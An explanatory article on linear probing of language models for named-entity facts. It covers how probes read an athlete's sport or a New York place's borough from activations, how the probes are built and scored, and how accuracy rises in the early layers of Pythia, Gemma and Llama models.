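# Probing language models for facts about named entities: the sport of an athlete and the borough of a New York place

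## Entities, attributes and the parts of a language model that a probe reads

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal state. A researcher runs text through a language model, records the numbers the model computes as it processes the text (its activations), and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from those numbers. In one family of experiments, the text is only the name of an athlete or a place in New York City, and the probe predicts the athlete's sport or the place's borough. The athlete or place is a named entity, and the sport or borough is one of its attributes.

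For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for probing, a handful of them of this kind. They ran the datasets through two open models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the basketball dataset, "Jimmy Butler" is labeled 1 and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, is labeled 0. In the Manhattan dataset, "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS" is labeled 1 and "PS 18 JOHN G WHITTIER", a public school, is labeled 0. Similar datasets cover football, baseball, Brooklyn and the Bronx. The athletes come from Stathead, a sports statistics service, and the places from earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark on how language models represent space and time.

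The input is only the name, with no surrounding sentence that mentions a team or a street. If a probe gives the right label for a name outside its training list, the answer can have come only from the model's weights or from a clue in the name. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they keep some trace of the texts in which the name occurred. As an example of a clue, Inwood is a neighbourhood at the northern end of Manhattan, and a person who knows this can place the basketball courts with Inwood in their name without having heard of them. The name "Steve Balboni" gives much less indication of his sport. Even the Inwood clue helps only if the model or the probe links the word to Manhattan.

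### From a name to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has one of 128,000 (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). "Michael Jordan" is typically two tokens, while the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into four in one example: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*).

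The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. At this stage the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text concerns the basketball player, the country or the river. Everything that tells them apart has to come from the layers that follow. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to the vector already present at a token's position. Leaving out some normalising steps, Geva and colleagues write the vector after layer ℓ as

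x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the attention part and m(ℓ) the output of the MLP part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. The layers communicate through it, and what one layer writes there persists unless a later one deletes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

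The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, reads a small part of the residual stream at each, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

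An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the stream. The nonlinear function lets a neuron respond strongly when two pieces of information are present together and hardly at all when either is present alone, which is the kind of response a name such as "Michael Jordan" requires.

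After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts the sport at "of", several positions after the name. To probe for the sport, the experimenter picks a layer and a token, which can come before "of", copies the residual stream vector there, and discards the rest of the run.

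### Why the final token of the name

Many people have the first name "Michael", and many others have the surname "Jordan". When the model processes "Michael", the surname is still to come, so no attention head can fetch it. Feucht and colleagues make the same point with the Space Needle in Seattle. The token "Space" might be the start of "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model cannot associate it with Seattle before "Needle" appears. They add that there are exceptions. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower. Athletes with rare first names are probably similar.

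At "Jordan", however, heads can bring forward information about "Michael", and the MLP layers can then act on the combination. Within a name, only the last token has access to all the others, so Geva and colleagues concentrated on it. In one demonstration they took the vector at the end of "Joe Montana" after layer 22 of GPT-J, an open 28-layer model from 2021, and converted it into vocabulary scores as if it had come from the last layer. The top-scoring tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Words after the name cannot have contributed to this result, because information flows only forwards.

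The model has to assemble most names from several tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, applied the Pythia models' tokenizer to a standard collection of news text with labelled names. They found that 87% of the mentions took two or more tokens, and the median was three. Capitalisation also affects how a name is split. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, according to Feucht and colleagues. The New York places in the probing dataset are written entirely in capitals, so their names probably split differently than they would in ordinary prose, and the model has to recognise them from token sequences it saw less often in training.

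A name often can't be recovered exactly from the vector at its final token. When Morand and colleagues tried to make models regenerate whole names from that vector alone, the best model matched about 65% of them exactly. One of the same models, Phi-2, reached 93% when it could also consult the original sentence and copy from it. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, information at the last token about which tokens make up the name fades rapidly in the early layers. These results don't rule out finding an athlete's sport there, because a vector can lose the spelling of a name while gaining facts about the entity. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the loss is a by-product of the model combining several tokens into a single unit of meaning, but this is still a hypothesis, and they tested it only on Llama models.

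Most probing studies use the final token. Kantamneni and colleagues read the last token of every prompt, which for a bare name is the last token of the name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token of a mention. When the name is inside a sentence, the model receives the sentence twice, and the vector comes from the second occurrence of the name, so it can reflect the words that followed the first.

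### What a probe is, and why it needs unseen names

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general scheme. The original model f is trained on some task, here predicting the next token. Given an input x, it produces an intermediate vector f_l(x) at layer l. The probe is a second function g that takes f_l(x) and predicts a property z, here "plays basketball" or "lies in Manhattan". Training on labelled examples changes g but not f.

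In the simplest and most common case, g is linear. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The model's layers also take their input from the residual stream through linear maps, as Elhage and colleagues describe, so later layers can pick out information in the same way as a linear probe. Elhage and colleagues also show that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of the vector to represent basketball. If the fact is there, it more likely lies along a direction that involves many entries, and a weighted sum can find such a direction.

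The same flexibility makes a probe's performance on its training examples useless as evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues train their standard probes on at most 1,024 examples, and the vectors in both of their models have more entries than that. With so many weights to adjust, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training names, including a random one. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore score each probe on at least 100 held-out examples per dataset.

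This test is unusually informative for facts about individuals. A persistent concern about probes, which *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises particularly about larger ones, is that a high score may mean only that the probe "learns the task" itself. The concern is serious for grammatical properties, because a powerful probe could learn the rule if given enough examples. Athletes' sports follow no comparable rule. Knowing that Jimmy Butler plays basketball doesn't help predict Steve Balboni's sport, so a probe trained on a thousand other players still needs information about Balboni in the activation.

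Results for places are harder to interpret because place names can share words. If the training list includes another site with "Inwood" in its name, the probe can learn that traces of the word "Inwood" go with Manhattan. It will then label the basketball courts correctly even if the model never connected Inwood with Manhattan. Parts of a name can appear in training even when the exact name is kept out, and the same problem arises with athletes who share a surname and a sport.

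### Readable, used and stored

If a probe does well on athletes it was not trained on, that is direct evidence only that a probe can read the sport from an activation. The claims that the model uses what the probe reads and that particular weights store the fact each need their own evidence.

Whether a probe can read an attribute depends on the layer, the token and the type of probe. A good score on unseen names shows that the vector at that layer and token carries information that a simple function can turn into the right label. If the score is poor, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out, or at another token.

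A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, and Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. The model and the probe are trained at different times for different tasks, and the probe's score is calculated without reference to the model's own predictions. The experiments he reviews, all on linguistic properties, have mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that it was using the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a highly readable property could do little harm to word prediction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property made no difference to the task, and probes could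 still recover it. To show that a model uses a property, an experimenter therefore has to change the activation and observe the output. The bare-name datasets contain no question to which the sport would be the answer.

A language model computes its activations afresh for every input, but its weights stay the same, so whatever connects Butler with basketball from one input to the next has to be stored in the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note by Olah, compares a network's parameters to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

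A probe on activations gives only indirect evidence about which weights store a fact. If the prompt were "the basketball star Jimmy Butler", attention heads could copy the sport from the earlier words, and the weights would not need to store it. When the prompt is only the name, a correct reading implies that some weights supplied the answer, unless the name itself contains clues. The probe cannot identify those weights because it receives only the vector after layer 10, which is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that ten attention parts and ten MLP parts have added to it.

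A model may also store part of a fact where a probe on the name would miss it. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that move an attribute to the position where the model answers often encode subject-attribute pairs in their own weights. These heads add their output to the residual stream at that position, which comes after the name.

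## How a probe for a sport or a borough is built and scored

Training a probe on a model's saved activations for a list of names is routine and takes little compute. Most of the decisions that affect what a score means come earlier, when the experimenter chooses the names, labels and prompts.

### Labels and names

Kantamneni and colleagues ask a separate yes-or-no question for each sport or borough they test. Yes-or-no labels suit their main interest, sparse autoencoders, which are networks whose units ideally each stand for one concept that is either present or absent. A Google DeepMind team studying how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports in 2023 instead used a single label that could be baseball, basketball or American football. The probes in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) predict the latitude and longitude of places in New York,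 the United States and the world.

These labels differ in how much information a probe needs to predict them. A yes-or-no probe for basketball can succeed without distinguishing football from baseball, while a three-way probe has to distinguish all three sports. Predicting coordinates takes more information than predicting a borough. A probe that placed every Manhattan site at the midpoint of Manhattan would get the borough right each time but miss all the differences in location within it.

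A probe could predict coordinates well even if the model didn't represent position itself. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model had a separate feature for membership of each country, a probe could compute latitude by multiplying each feature by its country's latitude and adding the results. The model would then represent only countries, and the probe would have learned where they are from its training labels. The same could happen with boroughs.

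The choice of names matters at least as much. The Google DeepMind team began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This suits a study of how successful recall works, but a score on these athletes is weak evidence of how many athletes the model has facts about. Such a filter can also let lucky guesses through. If the model guessed among three sports for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, it would be right about 333 times. The team set the 50% threshold to reduce this effect.

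For their world map, Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, using page views as a rough guide to what a model could be expected to have learned. Their 19,838 New York names come from the city's list of schools, churches, bridges, public housing and similar sites, after they removed many entries for buoys. Many of the remaining places are obscure. When a probe fails on one of these, the most likely reason may be that the model never learned where it is.

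### The prompt and the token

The model can receive the name alone or inside a prompt. The Google DeepMind team gave Pythia the sentence "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then the start of the same sentence about another athlete. They needed a prompt because they also wanted the model's own answers, and chose golf so the example would not favour any of the three sports tested.

A prompt that mentions sport makes a high score harder to interpret, since the earlier words might cause the model to retrieve a sport it would not retrieve from the name alone. The team therefore repeated the test on names alone, and the score fell only a little. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly found that asking a Llama 2 model for a place's location made little or no difference to what a probe could read at the place's name. To their surprise, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.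 Writing names in capitals also lowered it, though less. Kantamneni and colleagues write their New York names in capitals, so their borough scores may be somewhat lower than they would be with ordinary capitalization.

Even a bare name usually follows a special token that marks the start of the text. Language models often produce an extremely large vector at the first position and treat that position unusually. Without the marker, the athlete's first name would be in that position. Pythia was not trained with a start marker as such, but the Google DeepMind team added one because they had informally found that the model behaved better with it.

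For each layer, the experimenter then saves the residual stream vector at the final name token. With n names and d entries per vector, this gives a table of n rows and d columns for each layer. The value of d is about 3,500 in Gemma 2 9B and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B.

A probe at the end of the athlete's name shows that the sport is available before the prompt mentions sport. A probe at the final "of" in "plays the sport of" would mostly show that the answer had reached that token, since the model is about to produce it. As with the Eiffel Tower, some long names may identify an athlete before their last token, and the Google DeepMind team suspects that the model then looks up the sport at that earlier token.

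Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a probe that reads all the tokens. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the weights αₜ determine how much each token counts. On a random selection of 60 datasets, this probe left the basketball score almost unchanged but clearly raised the Manhattan score. The gain has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent the location at an earlier token of the name, or the probe may be detecting a revealing word such as "INWOOD" where it appears. A probe restricted to the last token can use such a word only if the model has passed some information about it to that token.

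### Splitting the names

A random split of the names will often put one building of a campus in the training set and another in the test set. The city's list of New York places gives an identifier to each complex, such as New York University or LaGuardia Airport, and Gurnee and Tegmark use it to keep all the sites of a complex on the same side of the split. Unrelated sites that share a neighbourhood's name can still end up on opposite sides.

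Kantamneni and colleagues use test sets that contain 1,945 examples on average. When they have more than 128 training examples, they fit the probe on 80% of them and use the other 20% as validation data to compare settings. With the maximum of 1,024 training examples, that is about 819 for fitting and 205 for validation. When they have 13 to 128, they use six-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training examples into six parts, train on five, score on the sixth, and repeat until they have scored on each part once.

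The test names should play no part in these comparisons. If someone trains fifty equally good probes and scores each on the same hundred names, some will do better than others by luck, and the best score will overstate how well any of them would do on new names. In an earlier blog post on the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels picked the best of their ordinary probing methods by its test score to give the sparse autoencoder probes stronger competition, and they openly called this cheating. In the later paper, Kantamneni and colleagues choose the method by its validation score and then report its test score.

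Choosing a layer raises the same problem, because an experimenter who tests every layer and reports the best one has made many comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues use one layer per model for all their datasets, layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary probes did best overall. This limits lucky choices on any single dataset, but the sport or the borough might be easier to read at another layer.

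### Logistic and ridge regression

For a yes-or-no label, the standard linear probe is logistic regression. With x for the activation vector, w for the weights and b for a constant, it converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

If w·x + b is zero, p is 0.5. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a basketball player and 0 for anyone else. The first part penalises confident mistakes. A basketball player to whom the probe gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to whom it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6.

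The second part, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in its training names. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten values of C, the inverse of the penalty strength, from 100,000, where the penalty has little effect, down to 0.00001, where it keeps the weights close to zero. They use the value that scores highest on the validation data.

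For three sports, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each sport k, and the softmax function turns the three results into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The probe predicts the sport with the highest probability. Adding the same vector to all three sets of weights does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between the sports' weights matter. With two classes, the formula reduces to the yes-or-no version, with w equal to the difference between the two weight vectors.

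For coordinates, Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per place, and let Y hold each place's latitude and longitude in two columns. The probe is a matrix W with d rows and two columns, and its predictions are AW. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the weights:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, and solving for W gives the second expression. A computer can therefore calculate the exact solution for ridge regression directly, whereas logistic regression needs a step-by-step search. The λI term guarantees that the inverse exists even when there are fewer places than entries in the vector. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well each training place can be predicted from all the others.

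### Other kinds of probe

Kantamneni and colleagues compare logistic regression with four alternatives, trying ten settings of each:

- PCA regression first reduces the vector to between 1 and 100 numbers, its positions along the directions in which the training activations vary most. It then applies logistic regression without a penalty.
- K-nearest neighbours finds the training names whose activations lie closest to the new one and lets their labels vote.
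- XGBoost adds up the outputs of 50 to 250 small decision trees, each of which splits the data on the values of a few entries.
- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network, with one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

PCA regression is still linear in the original vector. The other three methods can draw curved or irregular boundaries between the classes, so they could find information that a weighted sum would miss. But logistic regression had the highest test score more often than any other method at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Subhash and Josh found this interesting because several of the other methods have considerably more capacity. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar for coordinates and dates. An MLP probe with 256 neurons did little or no better than ridge regression on any of their datasets, and it did slightly worse on New York places.

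If a nonlinear probe had clearly outperformed a linear one, the information would have been present, but a later layer could not have extracted it with a single linear map. Even on held-out athletes, a nonlinear probe can exploit subtler patterns in names than a linear probe can, such as a combination of first name and surname that is common in one sport.

The software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* contains the datasets and the ordinary probes, which researchers can run on a model and layer of their choice.

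### AUC, accuracy and R²

Suppose a basketball probe's score, w·x + b, is 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3 for three basketball players, and 0.1 and −1.0 for two other athletes. If the probe predicts "basketball" whenever the score is above zero, it classifies the first two players and the last athlete correctly. It misclassifies the player at −0.3 and the athlete at 0.1, so its accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

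The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Pairing each of the three players with each of the two other athletes gives six pairs. The players at 2.1 and 0.4 both score above both of the other athletes. The player at −0.3 scores above the athlete at −1.0 but below the one at 0.1. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of basketball players the probe accepts against the share of other athletes it accepts, as the threshold falls. In the example, the probe first accepts two of the three players, then the athlete at 0.1, then the third player and finally the last athlete. The area is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1 = 5/6, the same number as before.

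Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 would increase the accuracy to 4 out of 5 and leave the AUC unchanged. Subhash and Josh chose AUC because it measures how well a probe separates the classes across all thresholds. However, a probe with a high AUC can still give poor yes-or-no answers. If every score in the example were 5 points higher, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the probe would call all five athletes basketball players.

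For coordinates, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for place i and ȳ is the average of the true values. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and a probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score. R² depends on how widely the places are spread. If a probe's typical error is 5 kilometres and the places in a city typically lie 10 kilometres from the average, R² is 1 − 25/100, or 0.75. On a world map, the same 5-kilometre error would give an R² of almost exactly 1.

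Gurnee and Tegmark add proximity error, which adjusts for local differences in density, because an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Lower is better, and random predictions give 0.5.

No general formula converts one of these scores into another. The invented probe has an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.6 on the same five athletes. With three equally common sports, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an accuracy of one third. Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If only a tenth of the places in a dataset lie in the Bronx, a probe that always predicts "not in the Bronx" is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that identifies every place's borough correctly may still have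 a modest R² for coordinates if it cannot locate places within a borough.

Even two scores of the same kind can be hard to compare if they were measured on different names. The Google DeepMind study measured accuracy only on athletes whose sport Pythia had already named correctly, so its scores would probably be lower on an unfiltered list.

### A probe computed from the model's weights

The Google DeepMind team also built a probe without training it. They used attention head 20 in layer 16 of Pythia 2.8B, after experiments had indicated that it plays a large part in carrying the sport from the athlete's name to the model's answer.

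A head reads a vector x through its value matrix W_V, which maps it to a much smaller vector, and writes the result back through its output matrix W_O. If the head attends only to the final name token, it adds W_O W_V x to the residual stream where the model answers (leaving out normalisation). The unembedding then scores each vocabulary token k by taking the dot product of its own vector uₖ with the stream. The head's direct contribution to the score of token k is therefore

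uₖ · (W_O W_V x) = (W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ uₖ) · x.

The right-hand side has the form of a linear probe with weights wₖ = W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ uₖ. The team computed these weights for the tokens " baseball", " basketball" and " football". Each token starts with a space because the tokenizer treats a word in running text and the space before it as one unit.

The probe still needs a constant for each sport. Without one, it might favour a sport for every name, simply because of something all the activations have in common. The team therefore subtracts the average activation x̄ before applying the weights:

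sₖ = wₖ · (x − x̄).

This amounts to setting bₖ to −wₖ·x̄. The probe predicts the sport with the highest sₖ. When this probe replaced everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, it gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

The probe can use the same weights at an earlier layer, provided x̄ is the average at that layer. This is equivalent to running the model up to that layer and replacing each later contribution to the stream, up to layer 16, with its average. Those averages cancel when the probe subtracts the mean, which leaves only the difference between this athlete's vector and the average at the earlier layer.

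The team considers this kind of probe more principled than a trained one because its weights have a known role in the model. It is also harder to overfit, since no step adjusts the weights to a list of athletes, and it uses up no labelled names that the team might want for later analysis. The team did need labels indirectly, to select the athletes and find the head. They also mention the option of building such a probe from every head and keeping the most accurate one. Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads, so the best score could be partly due to luck, and they recommend checking it on held-out data.

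A trained probe needs none of this groundwork. Training one at every layer and token takes little compute, and the team relied on this method for a significant part of the project before making the analysis more rigorous. These probes had already shown that the sport becomes readable within the first few layers, so the team knew where to search for the lookup. A trained probe can also use any linear trace of the sport, while the weights-derived probe can use only what one head reads. For some athletes, that head attends to an earlier token of the name, and a probe fixed at the final token can then miss the sport.

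The weights-derived method would be harder to apply to boroughs. It would require a head that carries boroughs to the answer and a single output token for each borough, which a two-word name such as "Staten Island" does not readily provide. A trained probe needs only a list of places and their boroughs.

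## How well an athlete's sport can be read at each layer

In Pythia 2.8B, a linear probe at the final name token can pick the correct sport out of three for about 90% of athletes after layer 6, roughly a fifth of the way through the model. Probe accuracy rises similarly early in larger models from 2024. How well these scores measure a model's knowledge depends on which athletes the experimenters chose.

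### Two lists of athletes

The Google DeepMind team took baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team probably discarded more athletes than it kept, even though it chose the smallest model that could do the task competently for many athletes.

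Kantamneni and colleagues draw on Stathead for their yes-or-no datasets on football, basketball and baseball, and do not describe such a filter. Their datasets can therefore include athletes whose sport Gemma 2 9B never learned, and the probe still has to label them.

### What the filter lets through

A filter that checks only whether the model's answer is correct also keeps lucky guesses. If the model guessed randomly about a thousand athletes it didn't know, the Google DeepMind team would expect 333 correct answers. If it also knew the sports of 1,167 other athletes, the filtered list would have 1,500 names, 22% of them included by luck. The model's accuracy on that list would not show this, because it is 100% for any list that keeps only correct answers.

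The 50% threshold removes guesses of this kind. If a model splits its probability equally among three sports, each gets at most a third, so an athlete whose sport is guessed this way cannot pass. The team also computed the probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so any probability that goes to other words, such as "his", makes the threshold harder to reach.

Confident guesses can still pass the filter. Suppose a thousand unknown athletes have names that resemble those of baseball players, so the model gives baseball a probability of 60% for each. If 600 of them do play baseball, the filter keeps those 600 and removes the other 400. Guessing baseball is then right for every remaining name, although it was right for only 60% of the original names.

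This selection can also raise a probe's score. The model computes its guess from its activations, so if the guess has already formed at the name, a probe can read it there, and on the filtered list the guess always matches the label. This affects the weights-derived probe most directly, because that probe follows the route by which the model produces its own answer. A score on these athletes is good evidence of how early the answer becomes readable, but weaker evidence that the answer comes from something the model learned about the athlete rather than from a guess based on the name.

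An experimenter could also keep the failures and study them separately. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) does this by dividing facts about football players, movies, cities and songs into known and forgotten, according to how highly the model scores the correct answer. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of Gemma 2 9B, this gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten examples. These counts depend on the cutoffs, and the paper tests several. Its probe predicts whether the model knows a fact, so it gives no score for how well an athlete's sport can be read.

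The same division would be useful for athletes. If a sport probe did well on athletes whose sport the model fails to name, either the activations contain facts that the model does not output, or the names alone are enough to predict the sport. If the probe did badly on them, the high scores on filtered lists would apply only to athletes whose sport the model can already name.

### The curve in Pythia 2.8B

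The embedding of the final name token, before any layer has processed it, often carries some information about the sport. For instance, a surname can be more common in one sport than in the others. For most athletes this is not enough to identify the sport, and it is still hard to read with a linear probe after layers 0 and 1.

Accuracy then climbs quickly to about 90% after layer 6 and largely levels off by around layer 8. It is 98% at layer 16, whose attention head supplied the probe's weights. On 1,500 athletes, that is about 150 errors after layer 6 and 30 at layer 16, a difference far too large to be due to chance in which athletes were on the list.

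These scores come from a probe that uses the same weights at every layer. A low score in an early layer could therefore mean that the sport is not there yet, or that it lies along a direction that the probe's weights do not match. A newly trained probe could find such a direction. But the team's trained probes also had good test accuracy by layer 6, so results from both methods indicate that most of the information is in place by then.

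The success of the fixed weights also shows that the early layers write the sport along nearly the same directions that a head in layer 16 reads.

Later layers may still add to the signal after accuracy levels off, because accuracy depends only on which sport has the highest score. A basketball player whose basketball score leads narrowly after layer 8 and widely after layer 15 counts as correct both times. The team suspects that the later MLP layers mostly strengthen the signal for a sport that earlier ones have looked up, which would explain why some of them have a large effect on the model's answer even though a probe no longer gains much from them.

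It is hard to say exactly which layer the lookup ends at. The team chose layer 6 but writes that almost any layer between 4 and 15 would have been defensible, because accuracy improved gradually as they included more layers. The gains start to shrink around layer 5.

### When the model sees only the name

The example about Tiger Woods that comes before the athlete's name in the full prompt might lead the model to retrieve the athlete's sport when it otherwise wouldn't. But when the team gave Pythia the name alone, the probe could still read the sport from an early layer with only a small drop in accuracy.

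A harsher test shows roughly how small the drop is. The team again used names alone, but also replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy was still 85% after layer 6 and 94% after layer 15. Since both changes reduce accuracy somewhat, removing only the prompt should leave it between 85% and about 90% after layer 6, and between 94% and 98% in the later layers.

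The model therefore seems to look up the sport when it reaches the end of the name, whether or not anything has suggested that sport matters. Presumably it does this even in texts about other subjects. The small drop may mean that the example helps the lookup a little. But a two-word input is also unusual for a language model, and this alone might make names slightly harder to recognise.

The example seems to hardly affect the lookup, yet without it Pythia 2.8B was significantly worse at naming sports and often gave substantial probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. The team guesses that the example indicates what kind of answer is expected, which raises the scores of all sports together. This would make a sport more likely relative to "his" without favoring one sport over another. If the guess is correct, a model can fail to name a sport in its output even though a probe can read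 the sport at the athlete's name.

The filter complicates this comparison a little. The team kept only athletes for whom the full prompt works, so the list would exclude any athlete whose sport the model retrieves only from the bare name.

### The same rise in three larger models

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, repeated the layer-by-layer test on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They wanted to find and edit the layers that look up an athlete's sport. They used the Google DeepMind team's athletes, 1,567 by their count, and trained logistic regression probes on the activations at different layers. Probe accuracy rose significantly in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and in layers 2 to 8 of the other two models.

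The models have different numbers of layers, so the same layer number can correspond to different depths. The table gives two depths for each model, the share of its layers that come before the rise starts and the share completed by the time the rise ends. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers in which accuracy mainly rises | Depth at start and end of the rise | Source |
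|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2 to 6 | 6% to 22% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 2 to 7 | 7% to 29% | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 2 to 8 | 5% to 21% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 2 to 8 | 6% to 28% | Guo and colleagues |

In all four models, the main rise ends in the first third of the layers. The end points are approximate because someone had to judge where each gradual curve stopped rising quickly. Moving an end point by one layer changes its depth by two to four percentage points.

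The models line up no better by relative depth than by layer number. Gemma 2 9B has ten more layers than Llama 3 8B, yet the rise ends at layer 8 in both. Looking up a sport may take a fixed number of steps, with a deeper model using its extra layers for other things. If so, the rise would end near layer 8 in an 80-layer model, whereas a fixed share of depth would put the end between layers 17 and 23. Four models of fairly similar size are too few to choose between these predictions.

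The repetition also makes lucky guesses less of a concern. The athletes are on the list because Pythia named their sport, but a lucky guess by Pythia gives Gemma or Llama no advantage unless all the models share an association, such as one between a surname and baseball. The list still favours athletes whom a fairly small model could recall, who are probably better known. The three larger models may well be slower or less accurate with obscure players.

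An editing experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some indication of how high the accuracy gets. They trained probes on most of the athletes and applied them to 16 or 64 others, whose sports they had tried to overwrite in the model. After edits that mainly changed the components that produce the answer, the probes still identified the athletes' original sports in the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Since the probes had not trained on these athletes, this suggests that the sport is nearly always readable in these models, at least for athletes on this list.

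### Basketball players without a filter

Kantamneni and colleagues tested athletes whom no model had preselected. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, logistic regression on the final name token reached an AUC of 0.995 for basketball. When a basketball player is paired with another athlete, the probe scores the basketball player higher in 199 of 200 pairs. The input was only the name, so the result also supports the conclusion from Pythia that a model needs no prompt about sport.

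An AUC this high is possible even if the model doesn't know an appreciable share of the athletes. Suppose that the probe perfectly separates 90% of the athletes in each group, and that the other 10% are unknown to the model and get random scores in the middle. Known basketball players still score above all unknown athletes, and unknown basketball players still score above all known athletes from the other group, so the probe can misrank a pair only when both athletes are unknown. This happens in 1% of pairs, and the probe ranks half of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.995. With a threshold in the middle, the accuracy would be about 95%.

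The example is invented, and the real errors may be distributed differently, but it shows that a probe could get this score even if its output were uninformative for one athlete in ten. The results of 0.995 on an unfiltered list and 98% on a filtered list may therefore be closer than they look, although the models, athletes and questions also differ.

The probe that reads every token of the name did hardly any better than the final token alone, with an AUC of 0.996. A probe that joined 20 numbers summarising each token's activation did slightly worse, at 0.988. Whatever Gemma 2 9B has computed about a basketball player seems to be available at the end of his name by layer 20. Even a single unit of a sparse autoencoder reached 0.943.

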